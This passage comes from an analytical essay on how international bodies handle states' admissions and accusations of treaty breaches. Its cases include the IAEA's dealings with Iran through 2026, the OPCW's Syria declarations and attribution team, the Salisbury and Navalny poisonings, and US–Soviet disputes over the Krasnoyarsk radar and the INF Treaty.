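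The Board was patient at first. In March 2004 ElBaradei noted "marked progress" in Iran's cooperation (IAEA, 2004), and the Board asked Iran for more. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2015 Iran and six major powers agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The referral let other countries impose a penalty that the Board could not, though it took almost a decade to reach that agreement.

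### The finding of June 2025 and the attacks

The next finding mostly concerned old activities. Inspectors had detected processed uranium at places that Iran had never declared, and the agency had been asking about it since 2019. It concluded that three sites had belonged to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran maintained that it had declared everything it had to. On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted the IAEA resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The Board published the resolution but postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council.

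Iran called the resolution political and ordered the construction of a new enrichment facility, Iran International reported. The same day, it declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the campaign, and attacks on nuclear sites continued until 24 June. The attacks began a day after the finding, but the timing does not show that the finding caused them, since Israel must have spent far longer than a day preparing an operation of that size.

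Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, citing its failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In September 2025 the two sides agreed on how to resume cooperation. Britain, France and Germany then restored the old UN sanctions over Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal, and Iran said it would suspend the September agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally cancelled the agreement in November, after the Board passed another critical resolution, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

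The Board put off its report to the Security Council for 15 months. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western powers argued that the delay had not made Iran more cooperative. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to send the report. New sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

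The referral also mattered less than the one in 2006 because the old sanctions had already returned. Russia and China could not veto their return, because under the 2015 deal the sanctions came back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Only four members voted to do so, according to the United Nations.

At the Security Council in October, Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, again asked Iran for access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By late November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. It also could not account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Grossi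 has said could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Iran has said that it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens more attacks. Speaking for the four Western powers in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) accepted that safety concerns had affected the agency's work but denied that any technical or safety reason still prevented visits. The war began the day after the finding, so nobody can tell how Iran would have responded to the finding alone.

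After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran also wrote to the IAEA about the need to stop such information from being "disclosed, misused or exploited", the Associated Press reported. This is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring can help a rival attack. An enemy with bombers could use the location of an enrichment plant, and Iran may doubt that any agency could keep it secret. But Iran was hiding nuclear sites more than twenty years before these attacks, so they cannot explain all its secrecy.

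### Leniency after an admission

| Case | What others already knew | What the state admitted | What the Board and Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2004 | The IAEA had plutonium traces and wanted to inspect the laser centre | Plutonium and enrichment experiments, with some left out | The Board criticised it without a finding or referral |
| Libya, 2003–04 | Britain and the United States had found centrifuge parts | A nuclear weapons programme | The Board made a finding and commended Libya; the Council welcomed its decision |
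| Iran, 2002–06 | Exiles had exposed Natanz | Past nuclear work, without the advanced centrifuges | The Board made a finding in 2005; the Council imposed sanctions |
| Iran, 2025–26 | The IAEA had found uranium at undeclared sites | Nothing about those sites | The Board made a finding and referred it 15 months later |

Each of these governments admitted something that someone already suspected. Suspicion was weakest in the case of South Korea's laser experiments, because the agency had asked to see the centre but had no proof that anyone had enriched uranium there.

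South Korea's alliance with the United States may have helped it, but the Board commended Libya, which had been an American enemy for decades. Both countries had ended the work and opened their sites to inspectors, while Iran continued to develop enrichment and disclosed its past work in stages. The Board may therefore have rewarded governments more for stopping the work than for admitting it. The effects of stopping and admitting are hard to separate with only three countries, whose programmes differed enormously in size.

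### Confidentiality for accusers

Confidentiality at the IAEA may be more useful to governments that supply evidence against others. Suppose a government has a satellite photograph of a rival's secret nuclear plant. Publishing it could bring pressure on the rival, which Carnegie and Carson call an "incrimination benefit". But the photograph would also show the rival how it had been caught, and the rival could then move the work underground, which they call an "adaptation cost". In one of their examples, Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, and Serbian leaders were then able to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. Carnegie and Carson therefore argue that an organisation able to keep such evidence secret will receive more of it.

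Carnegie and Carson tested this idea on the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). The agency had begun accepting intelligence about its members in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their later book. Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence that governments had given the agency and analysed all the cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that improvements in the agency's ability to protect intelligence led governments to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

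Fewer suspected facilities may not mean fewer undeclared ones, since suspicions can be wrong and a well-hidden site may never be suspected. Still, extra intelligence would normally raise more suspicions, so a fall is better evidence of deterrence than it first appears. The larger difficulty is that other things changed over the same years, including the end of the Cold War and the wider access that the Additional Protocol gave inspectors in many countries.

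The finding is about states that accuse others, so it does not show that secrecy persuades wrongdoers to confess. In Carnegie and Carson's theory, a government faces a dilemma only if it would gain by informing others. A government that would only incriminate itself keeps quiet. Shared intelligence might still encourage confessions by making such a government more likely to be caught.

It is also hard to establish why an accuser stayed silent. In a draft chapter of their book, Carnegie and Carson use American silence about Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1978 to illustrate the need to protect sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* they had attributed the concealment of the same programme to the fear that other countries would follow Pakistan. Officials may well have had both motives, but the silence alone is weak evidence for either theory.

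The main objection to the system is that it gives power to states with good intelligence services. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that such states can influence whom the IAEA investigates by choosing when to share information. The United States shares more intelligence with the agency than any other country does, and *Briefly Noted* says the result is closer scrutiny of Iran than of American allies such as Pakistan. Pakistan is an imperfect example because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency can inspect only some of its facilities. The South Korean case suggests that the agency can partly remedy the problem by collecting its own evidence. It found the plutonium traces in its own samples, so it could question an American ally without waiting for intelligence from Washington.

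## Chemical weapons: confidential declarations and public attribution

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives each member's declarations to all the others, whereas the IAEA keeps most of what a country tells it from other governments. The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned making, keeping or using chemical weapons since 1997. Nearly every country has joined. A new member has 30 days to declare any weapons and weapons factories, and must then destroy them. For Syria, the OPCW also has a team that publicly names those who carried out chemical attacks. Since President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors have been able to compare what his government declared with what it kept.

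### Secret from the public, open to other members

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, information is confidential if the state it concerns says so, or if the Director-General, who runs the organisation, thinks that releasing it could damage that state or the working of the treaty. Other members still routinely receive declarations and general reports on inspections, and must protect them. The public may see general information that the members have agreed to release, and anything else the state concerned consents to publish.

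Staff grade confidential papers as restricted, protected or highly protected. According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), the grade depends on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give somebody. Only staff who need a paper may see it, and a state gets 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see information about it. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance. They also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. But under the annex, the organisation is not liable if its staff leak, so a state harmed by a leak cannot expect the organisation to compensate it.

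South Korea has used these rules to keep its name out of the OPCW's public documents. When it joined, it declared a stock of chemical weapons and asked not to be identified, so the documents refer only to "a State Party". It finished destroying the stock in 2008. Specialists have long known that the country was South Korea. Its declaration did not admit a breach, because having a stock was not a breach as long as the country declared it.

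The latest revision of the OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) forbids a state to use the confidentiality label "to conceal non-compliance". The rule does little to stop a state determined to cheat, which can leave a stock out of its declaration. For a state considering confessing, confidentiality offers some protection from journalists and voters, but rival governments that belong to the convention will receive the corrected declaration like all other members.

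### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then negotiated a plan with Russia for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention in September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syria did not publish the full declaration, but documents on the OPCW's website mentioned 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025). Ships carried the declared chemicals away in 2014 to be destroyed, and inspectors eventually confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 production facilities it had declared.

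The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, though some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left. Since April 2014, the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team had been asking about gaps in the declaration. Syria amended it at least 17 times and acknowledged that the original was incomplete. In 2014, for example, it added a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. Some omissions may have been honest mistakes, but al-bab notes that suspicions of deliberate concealment grew.

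Assad's government could have corrected its declaration at any point in ten years of questioning, and for the first six it faced no formal penalty for its errors. Like Iraq in the 1990s, it gave partial answers that kept the talks going but didn't resolve the disputes. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 disputed issues since 2014, seven of them resolved. The other 19 involve "large quantities" of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

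### From confirming attacks to naming attackers

Chemical attacks in Syria continued after the country joined the convention. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could say whether someone had used chemicals as a weapon but not who had done it. Readers of its reports could sometimes work out who was responsible. For instance, witnesses described barrels of chlorine falling from helicopters, and only the government had helicopters.

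In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The mechanism blamed the Syrian armed forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In October 2017 it blamed Syria for releasing sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, killing more than 80 people. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed proposals to renew the investigation, and it ended in November with several important cases unexamined.

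Supporters of attribution then took the matter to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. Sixty-five members asked for a special session, which met in June 2018. Britain, which had accused Russia three months earlier of the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, drafted the decision with the support of 30 other countries. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, the members defeated five proposed amendments and adopted the decision by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The decision needed a two-thirds majority and got 77 per cent, because abstentions do not count. It would have got 62 per cent if they did.

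Russia objected to the decision on legal grounds. The Russian Embassy in Sri Lanka argued that the convention does not provide for a body to determine who used chemical weapons, so the members would have had to amend the treaty. It also argued that the decision intruded on the Security Council's powers. *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), published by the Russian Embassy in Nepal, adds that the decision politicised the organisation and deepened its divisions.

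The first objection has some merit, since the treaty's text does not mention attribution. But the members have a general power to take measures to ensure compliance, and they can hardly judge whether a state has complied with a ban on using chemical weapons without asking whether it used them. A single vote against defeats an amendment, so Russia was in effect proposing a procedure that it or Syria could block. The objection about the Security Council has the same weakness, because Russia had just used its veto there.

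The decision was narrower than its critics feared. It required the OPCW's staff to identify perpetrators in Syria. Elsewhere, it endorsed attribution only in principle and offered expert help to any state that asked. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), a general power to identify attackers anywhere was "out of the question" in 2018.

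### The findings and the suspension

The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah twice and chlorine once in March 2017. In later reports, the team blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. It also blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack in 2015.

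The Ltamenah finding also cast doubt on Syria's declaration, since a government that dropped sarin in 2017 could not have given up all its sarin in 2014. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member countries, drew this conclusion in July 2020, HSToday reported. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and settle the outstanding questions about its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

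In April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, which they had never done to a member before. Syria would regain its rights once it had met all three demands, so the penalty was also meant as an incentive to disclose. A government fighting for survival was unlikely to care much about losing its vote in The Hague, and Assad disclosed nothing significant in response.

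### What Syria has disclosed since Assad

Syria's new government has let inspectors into the country since March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 places, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. Buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. The OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 locations might have been involved, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared.

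Inspectors and Syrian teams made the largest find in May 2026. At three locations they found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, a chemical that Assad's forces used to stabilise sarin, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

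Syria then declared another production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents and some empty munitions (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria. By October the government had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). In early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

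The record is still incomplete, and Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect Syria ever to produce a fully accurate declaration. Seventy-five undeclared gas cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Inspectors had to leave the country in March 2026 because of the war with Iran. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from radicals. Katoub told Flatoff's magazine that Israeli strikes had made the search harder.

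Neither confidential questioning nor public attribution made Assad's government reveal these weapons. After it fell, its successors had strong reasons to reveal them. They could blame the old government, they wanted the country's treaty rights back, and many of their supporters came from places that Assad's forces had gassed. They have also arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme. Syria's disclosure resembles Russia's admission of the Soviet germ programme in 1992, when a new leader could confess to what his predecessors had done.

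The 2013 declaration still did a great deal of good, because it led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that might otherwise have been used in the war. But Syria made it under threat of attack, so the promise of confidentiality can have had little influence on its decision. The questioning that followed achieved much less, though it left the OPCW with a detailed list of discrepancies, which must have helped inspectors once they could travel freely. The new finds support the Executive Council's 2020 conclusion that Syria had not declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons.

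### Libya and Albania

In the previous decade Libya had also admitted to a chemical weapons programme but concealed part of it. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it gave up its nuclear programme, and in 2004 it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. Other governments treated Libya as a model of disarmament. In late 2011, within weeks of Gaddafi's death, the new authorities told the OPCW about a further stock, and in January 2012 inspectors confirmed that it included several hundred munitions filled with mustard. Gaddafi could have declared this stock at little risk during the previous seven years, since he had already admitted to far more. His motive is unknown, but the case shows that even a large declaration can be incomplete.

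Albania's omission was probably innocent. It declared no chemical weapons when it joined the convention, but in late 2002 officials came across about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in old bunkers. The communist government had acquired it in the 1970s and left few records. Albania declared the agent in 2003, and the United States paid for most of the destruction. In 2007 Albania became the first country to finish destroying its declared stockpile.

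The managerial school would expect this, since a government that discovered an error reported it and got help. But Albania had little reason to hide the stock, which was old, useless to it and dangerous to store. Libya's new leaders also had little reason to hide weapons, since they could blame their predecessors and expect foreign help with the destruction. Countries that still want their weapons may behave differently.

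### Salisbury and Navalny

Outside Syria, a state that suspects a chemical attack can ask the OPCW for technical help, and it then has a lot of influence over how much the public learns. Britain asked for this help after somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. The OPCW sent its own team to collect samples and confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a nerve agent of the Novichok type, which the Soviet Union had developed. At Britain's request, it published a summary that did not name the chemical and gave the full report to all members, including Russia. The OPCW did not say who was responsible in either version. The British government accused Russia, which denied responsibility.

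Germany made a similar request in 2020, after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia and was flown to Berlin for treatment. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was related to the listed Novichoks but was not itself on the convention's list of banned chemicals. Germany also had the OPCW publish a summary that left out the chemical's name. Nine days later, the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a research institute.

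| Arrangement | What it can establish | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission | Whether somebody used chemicals in Syria | The OPCW's members |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–17 | Who used them in Syria | The Security Council, where Russia has a veto |
| Investigation and Identification Team | Who used them in Syria | The OPCW's members, by a two-thirds vote |
| Technical help | Which chemical somebody used | The state that asks for it |

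A requesting state that decides what to publish can withhold details that would help somebody make the poison, or that would reveal what its laboratories can detect, and still have independent experts confirm its main claim. But it could also publish a result that supports its accusation and suppress one that does not. Britain partly met this concern by letting Russia see the full report.

The effect of the OPCW's analysis in the Salisbury case is hard to judge. More than 20 countries had expelled over 100 Russian diplomats by the end of March, two weeks before the OPCW reported, so those governments must have relied on Britain's word and their own intelligence. The analysis may have mattered more to countries that had not yet taken sides, but nobody has measured this.

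### Did attribution do any good?

Supporters argue that naming attackers keeps up the stigma against chemical weapons. Syria and Russia always denied using them and never defended their use, which shows that the stigma exists. But this was true before the attribution team existed, so its reports cannot be the source. A better argument is that if the OPCW had kept confirming attacks without saying who was behind them, other governments might have concluded that they could use chemical weapons and deny it. This is plausible but, like other claims about deterrence, hard to test.

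The case for preserving evidence is stronger. Samples degrade, witnesses die or forget, and a government can clean up a site. The team collects and analyses such evidence and passes its findings to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. In September 2026 Syria's UN ambassador said the country was preparing the first court hearing of chemical weapons suspects. If trials go ahead, evidence that investigators gathered while Assad was in power could be important, whatever effect it had on him at the time.

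Critics reply that attribution did not stop the attacks. The Joint Investigative Mechanism first blamed Syrian forces in August 2016, and the sarin attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun followed in the spring of 2017. This is good evidence that naming alone did not deter Assad, and it fits the finding that governments tend to dismiss criticism from rivals. It is not evidence against the OPCW's own team, which member states created only later, two months after the Douma attack. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after Douma, but the United States had bombed Syrian targets in response, and Assad had won back most of the territory around Damascus. These events could also explain the decline, so the OPCW's team should not be credited with it.

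The charge that attribution divided the organisation is partly right. The OPCW had usually decided by consensus, but contested votes on Syria became routine. Its five-yearly review conferences in 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document. Before the 2018 conference, CBW Events had singled out Syria and Salisbury as subjects on which agreement would be hard. Russia was still attacking the organisation in June 2026, when its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

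The members were already divided over who had gassed Syrian civilians, and refusing to name those responsible would not have ended that dispute. They also kept cooperating where their interests allowed. In November 2019 they agreed without a vote to add Novichok agents to the list of banned chemicals, partly on a proposal from Russia. Russia and Syria both stayed in the convention. The damage from public attribution looks real but limited, and seems worth accepting if the evidence does lead to convictions.

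Attribution may do more to discourage self-reporting, because a government that corrects its declaration could be supplying evidence for a prosecution. Since June 2025 the OPCW has handled Syria's declaration through an Office of Special Missions, which also works to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks. This arrangement suits Syria's new leaders, who want the weapons found and the culprits tried. A government that had ordered the attacks would have good reason to tell such an office as little as possible.

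## Public accusations and private talks in US–Russia arms control

No body like the OPCW could rule on nuclear disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia. Each country watched the other with its own satellites and decided for itself whether it had seen a breach. It could then raise the matter in a private commission the two had set up for the purpose, or make the accusation public.

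### The two commissions

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to deal with questions about the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, both signed that May. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commission's regulations barred either side from publishing the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. The ABM Treaty also let either country volunteer any information it thought necessary to show that it was complying, so a country could use the commission to disclose its own violations as well as to raise complaints about the other.

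Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended this secrecy at a closed hearing in 1979. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), he called the commission a "silent service" and said privacy made its exchanges "rather candid and direct" by international standards. He conceded that Americans generally prefer openness, but said the government had told the relevant congressional committees about every specific understanding. Buchheim was praising his own commission, and his Soviet counterparts had another reason to be candid, since they knew American satellites had photographed most of what they were discussing.

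The commission settled several disputes. In 1973 the United States noticed Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design and suspected that they would hold extra missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were for launch crews, and the Americans accepted this after watching the sites for a few years. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American silos were blocking its satellites' view, and the United States made the shelters smaller. The Americans also objected when the Soviet Union used an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles in flight, and the practice soon stopped. The two governments later agreed what would count as testing "in ABM mode". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) mentions this as one of several agreed statements on unclear points in the treaty.

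Early in 1976 the Soviet Union acknowledged in the commission that it had missed a deadline for dismantling old missile launchers. It promised to finish by June, and did. This is about as close as the two countries came to confidential self-reporting, though the United States could count the launchers by satellite.

The New START treaty of 2010, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission. It had to meet at least twice a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and it too worked in private. It could agree on technical changes to the treaty's procedures but not alter either side's substantive rights, as the U.S. State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) explains. Much of its work was dull, such as a discussion in November 2013 about where to copy a submarine missile's serial number so that inspectors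 could read it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *New START BCC Plenary Statements (from BCC VI)* (2013).

Larger complaints could stay unresolved for years. Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had disabled some submarine launch tubes and bombers that it no longer counted under the treaty, and the two sides never fully settled the matter.

These commissions offered a different kind of confidentiality from a treaty secretariat. Under New START, each country told the other how many warheads sat on each deployed missile, but the treaty restricted what either could release to the public, as the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011) pointed out. A government could therefore admit a problem without telling its voters, its allies or third countries, but it had to make the admission to its main rival.

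### Compliance reports and counter-charges

The American government publicly names states that break treaties mainly through an annual report to Congress, which federal law requires. The State Department writes the report, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur. The department distinguishes a "violation", where it has concluded that a state broke a binding agreement, from a "compliance concern", where the facts or the law remain uncertain. In the April 2025 edition, it found that Russia was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but expressed only concern about China. The government puts anything it will not publish in secret annexes.

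The State Department also assesses the United States, and in 2025 it found the country in full compliance with every agreement. Readers have to take much of the department's compliance report on trust. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary on an earlier edition, mainly criticized the report for offering little evidence for its charges.

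Public charges can also hinder private talks. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that this happened in Ronald Reagan's first term, when the administration played down the Standing Consultative Commission and newspapers were full of allegations of Soviet cheating. A Soviet commissioner who made a concession in private would have confirmed Washington's public charges. The administration already distrusted the commission, so publicity was probably only part of the problem.

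Moscow has usually denied US accusations and published complaints of its own. Some of these had substance, so outsiders cannot easily dismiss them all as propaganda.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar by satellite in mid-1983 and raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn. Soviet officials answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In January 1984 the Reagan administration publicly called it "almost certainly" a violation. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from 1985, recalls that phrase, but by then the administration no longer qualified the charge with "almost".

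Soviet leaders had known they were taking a risk. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Savel'yev and Detinov. The military wanted early warning of missiles from the north-east. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper than a permitted site such as Noril'sk, in the Arctic, which had terrible weather and no infrastructure for construction. The claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space was not entirely false, since it could do that too.

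By December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, had conceded in an internal note, published by the National Security Archive, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The Soviet government still denied this in public. In 1987 it let American visitors tour the unfinished site, and the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that this was perhaps a way of acknowledging a mistake without saying so.

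Soviet officials also pointed to American radars at Fylingdales in England and at Thule in Greenland, which is mentioned in the internal paper *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). Neither site met the treaty's periphery rule, since both are outside the United States. Washington replied that it was only modernising radars that predated the treaty. This defence was arguable, but no better than some of the Soviet arguments that the Chayeses had treated as open questions.

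The pressure peaked in August 1988, when the United States said at a review of the ABM Treaty in Geneva that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union demolished the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The United States also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty.

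In private, the two sides were more practical. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Shevardnadze offered to turn the radar into a space centre. According to a memorandum to George Shultz, the American secretary of state, published by the Office of the Historian, he and Shevardnadze also discussed dismantling the radar and perhaps building a space facility on the site, or pairing its removal with a friendly statement about the ABM Treaty. These ideas would have spared the Soviet Union some embarrassment. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to give.

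In September 1989, Krepon writes, Shevardnadze privately told Shultz's successor, James Baker, that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for early warning, that the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience and to save money, and that it would dismantle the radar. He made the admission publicly to the Soviet legislature a month later.

A new leader was evidently not enough to end the Soviet denials. When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, Ustinov was dead, and Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons. But his government went on denying the violation for more than four years, nearly three of them after Katayev's note. Publicity was not enough either, since it had run for over a year under Gorbachev's predecessors without any visible effect.

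The most plausible explanation is that Gorbachev wanted something the United States could withhold. Washington could have set the same condition privately, but publicity made the threat believable because no administration could easily have signed a new treaty while the radar stood after telling voters for years that it was illegal. Publicity also brought in critics whom Moscow could not dismiss as enemies. Paul Warnke, a former arms control negotiator, called the radar a violation in testimony to Congress, and George Kennan and Robert McNamara, both strong supporters of arms control, rejected the Soviet explanation in print. Terman and Voeten's finding that governments listen more to friendly critics suggests that this criticism mattered, though Krepon does not show that it did.

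The Soviet Union also gained from confessing. Reagan had used the radar to argue for his missile defences, and the admission removed that argument, "as Shevardnadze no doubt intended", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*. The Soviet Union gave up very little, because the radar was unfinished and an enemy could have destroyed it quickly in a war.

### The missile and the INF Treaty

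The Krasnoyarsk radar was enormous and could not move, so an accuser could easily show that it existed. The Russian missile that broke the INF Treaty was small and mobile, and the evidence of its range came from tests that only intelligence agencies had followed.

The United States complained privately for about fourteen months before it publicly accused Russia, in July 2014, of violating the INF Treaty by testing a cruise missile. President Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin the day the news came out, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of violating arms control treaty by testing cruise missile* (2014). By then six years had passed since the first tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* offers two possible explanations for the delay. American intelligence agencies may have disagreed about the missile, or its early flights may have stayed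 within the 500-kilometre limit and a longer flight in 2012 or 2013 may have settled the question.

In its public finding, the United States cited a ground-launched cruise missile but did not say which one. Russia replied that the United States had provided "absolutely no proof", as the Arms Control Association reported, and made accusations of its own.

| Russian charge | American reply |
|---|---|
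| Rockets used as targets in missile defence tests resembled banned missiles | The treaty allowed boosters for research and testing |
| Armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile | A drone returns and lands, and a missile does not |
| Missile defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | The launchers on land lacked the necessary software and equipment, and had never fired one |

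Russia's strongest charge concerned the American launchers in Romania. American ships fire Tomahawks from a similar launcher, and Russia had no right to inspect the Romanian site to check what the launchers there lacked for firing them. In August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a launcher of this type on land. The test showed that such a launcher could be converted, but not that anyone had converted the ones in Romania while the treaty was in force.

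American officials released their evidence slowly. In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the INF Treaty's private commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017. A year later the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had cheated. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for use on ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile of prohibited range.

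### Did withholding the details weaken the charge?

Publishing details of the tests would have shown Russia what foreign sensors could see and helped it adapt, a problem Carnegie and Carson describe. But the State Department said in its 2017 compliance report that it had already given Russia a good deal of detail in private, including the coordinates of tests and the names of companies involved. After that, withholding the details from the public could not hide much from Moscow. It may still have kept other countries from identifying sources, or it may just have been official habit.

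The silence made the American accusation easier to dismiss. Three years after the public finding, The Moscow Times (2017) could still describe the American claims as "vague". Until Washington published the missile's name, Russian officials could say that they did not know which one the Americans meant. Once it did, they had to acknowledge the 9M729, but they said its range was legal, and in January 2019 they displayed one to foreign military officials and journalists. Few Western governments took the display seriously, because a parked missile does not show how far it can fly.

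The allies' statements also became firmer as the details came out. In July 2018 NATO leaders said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible" assessment. In December, days after Coats spoke, NATO foreign ministers stated that Russia had broken the treaty. But President Trump had also announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, and European governments may have taken the firmer position partly to avoid a public split.

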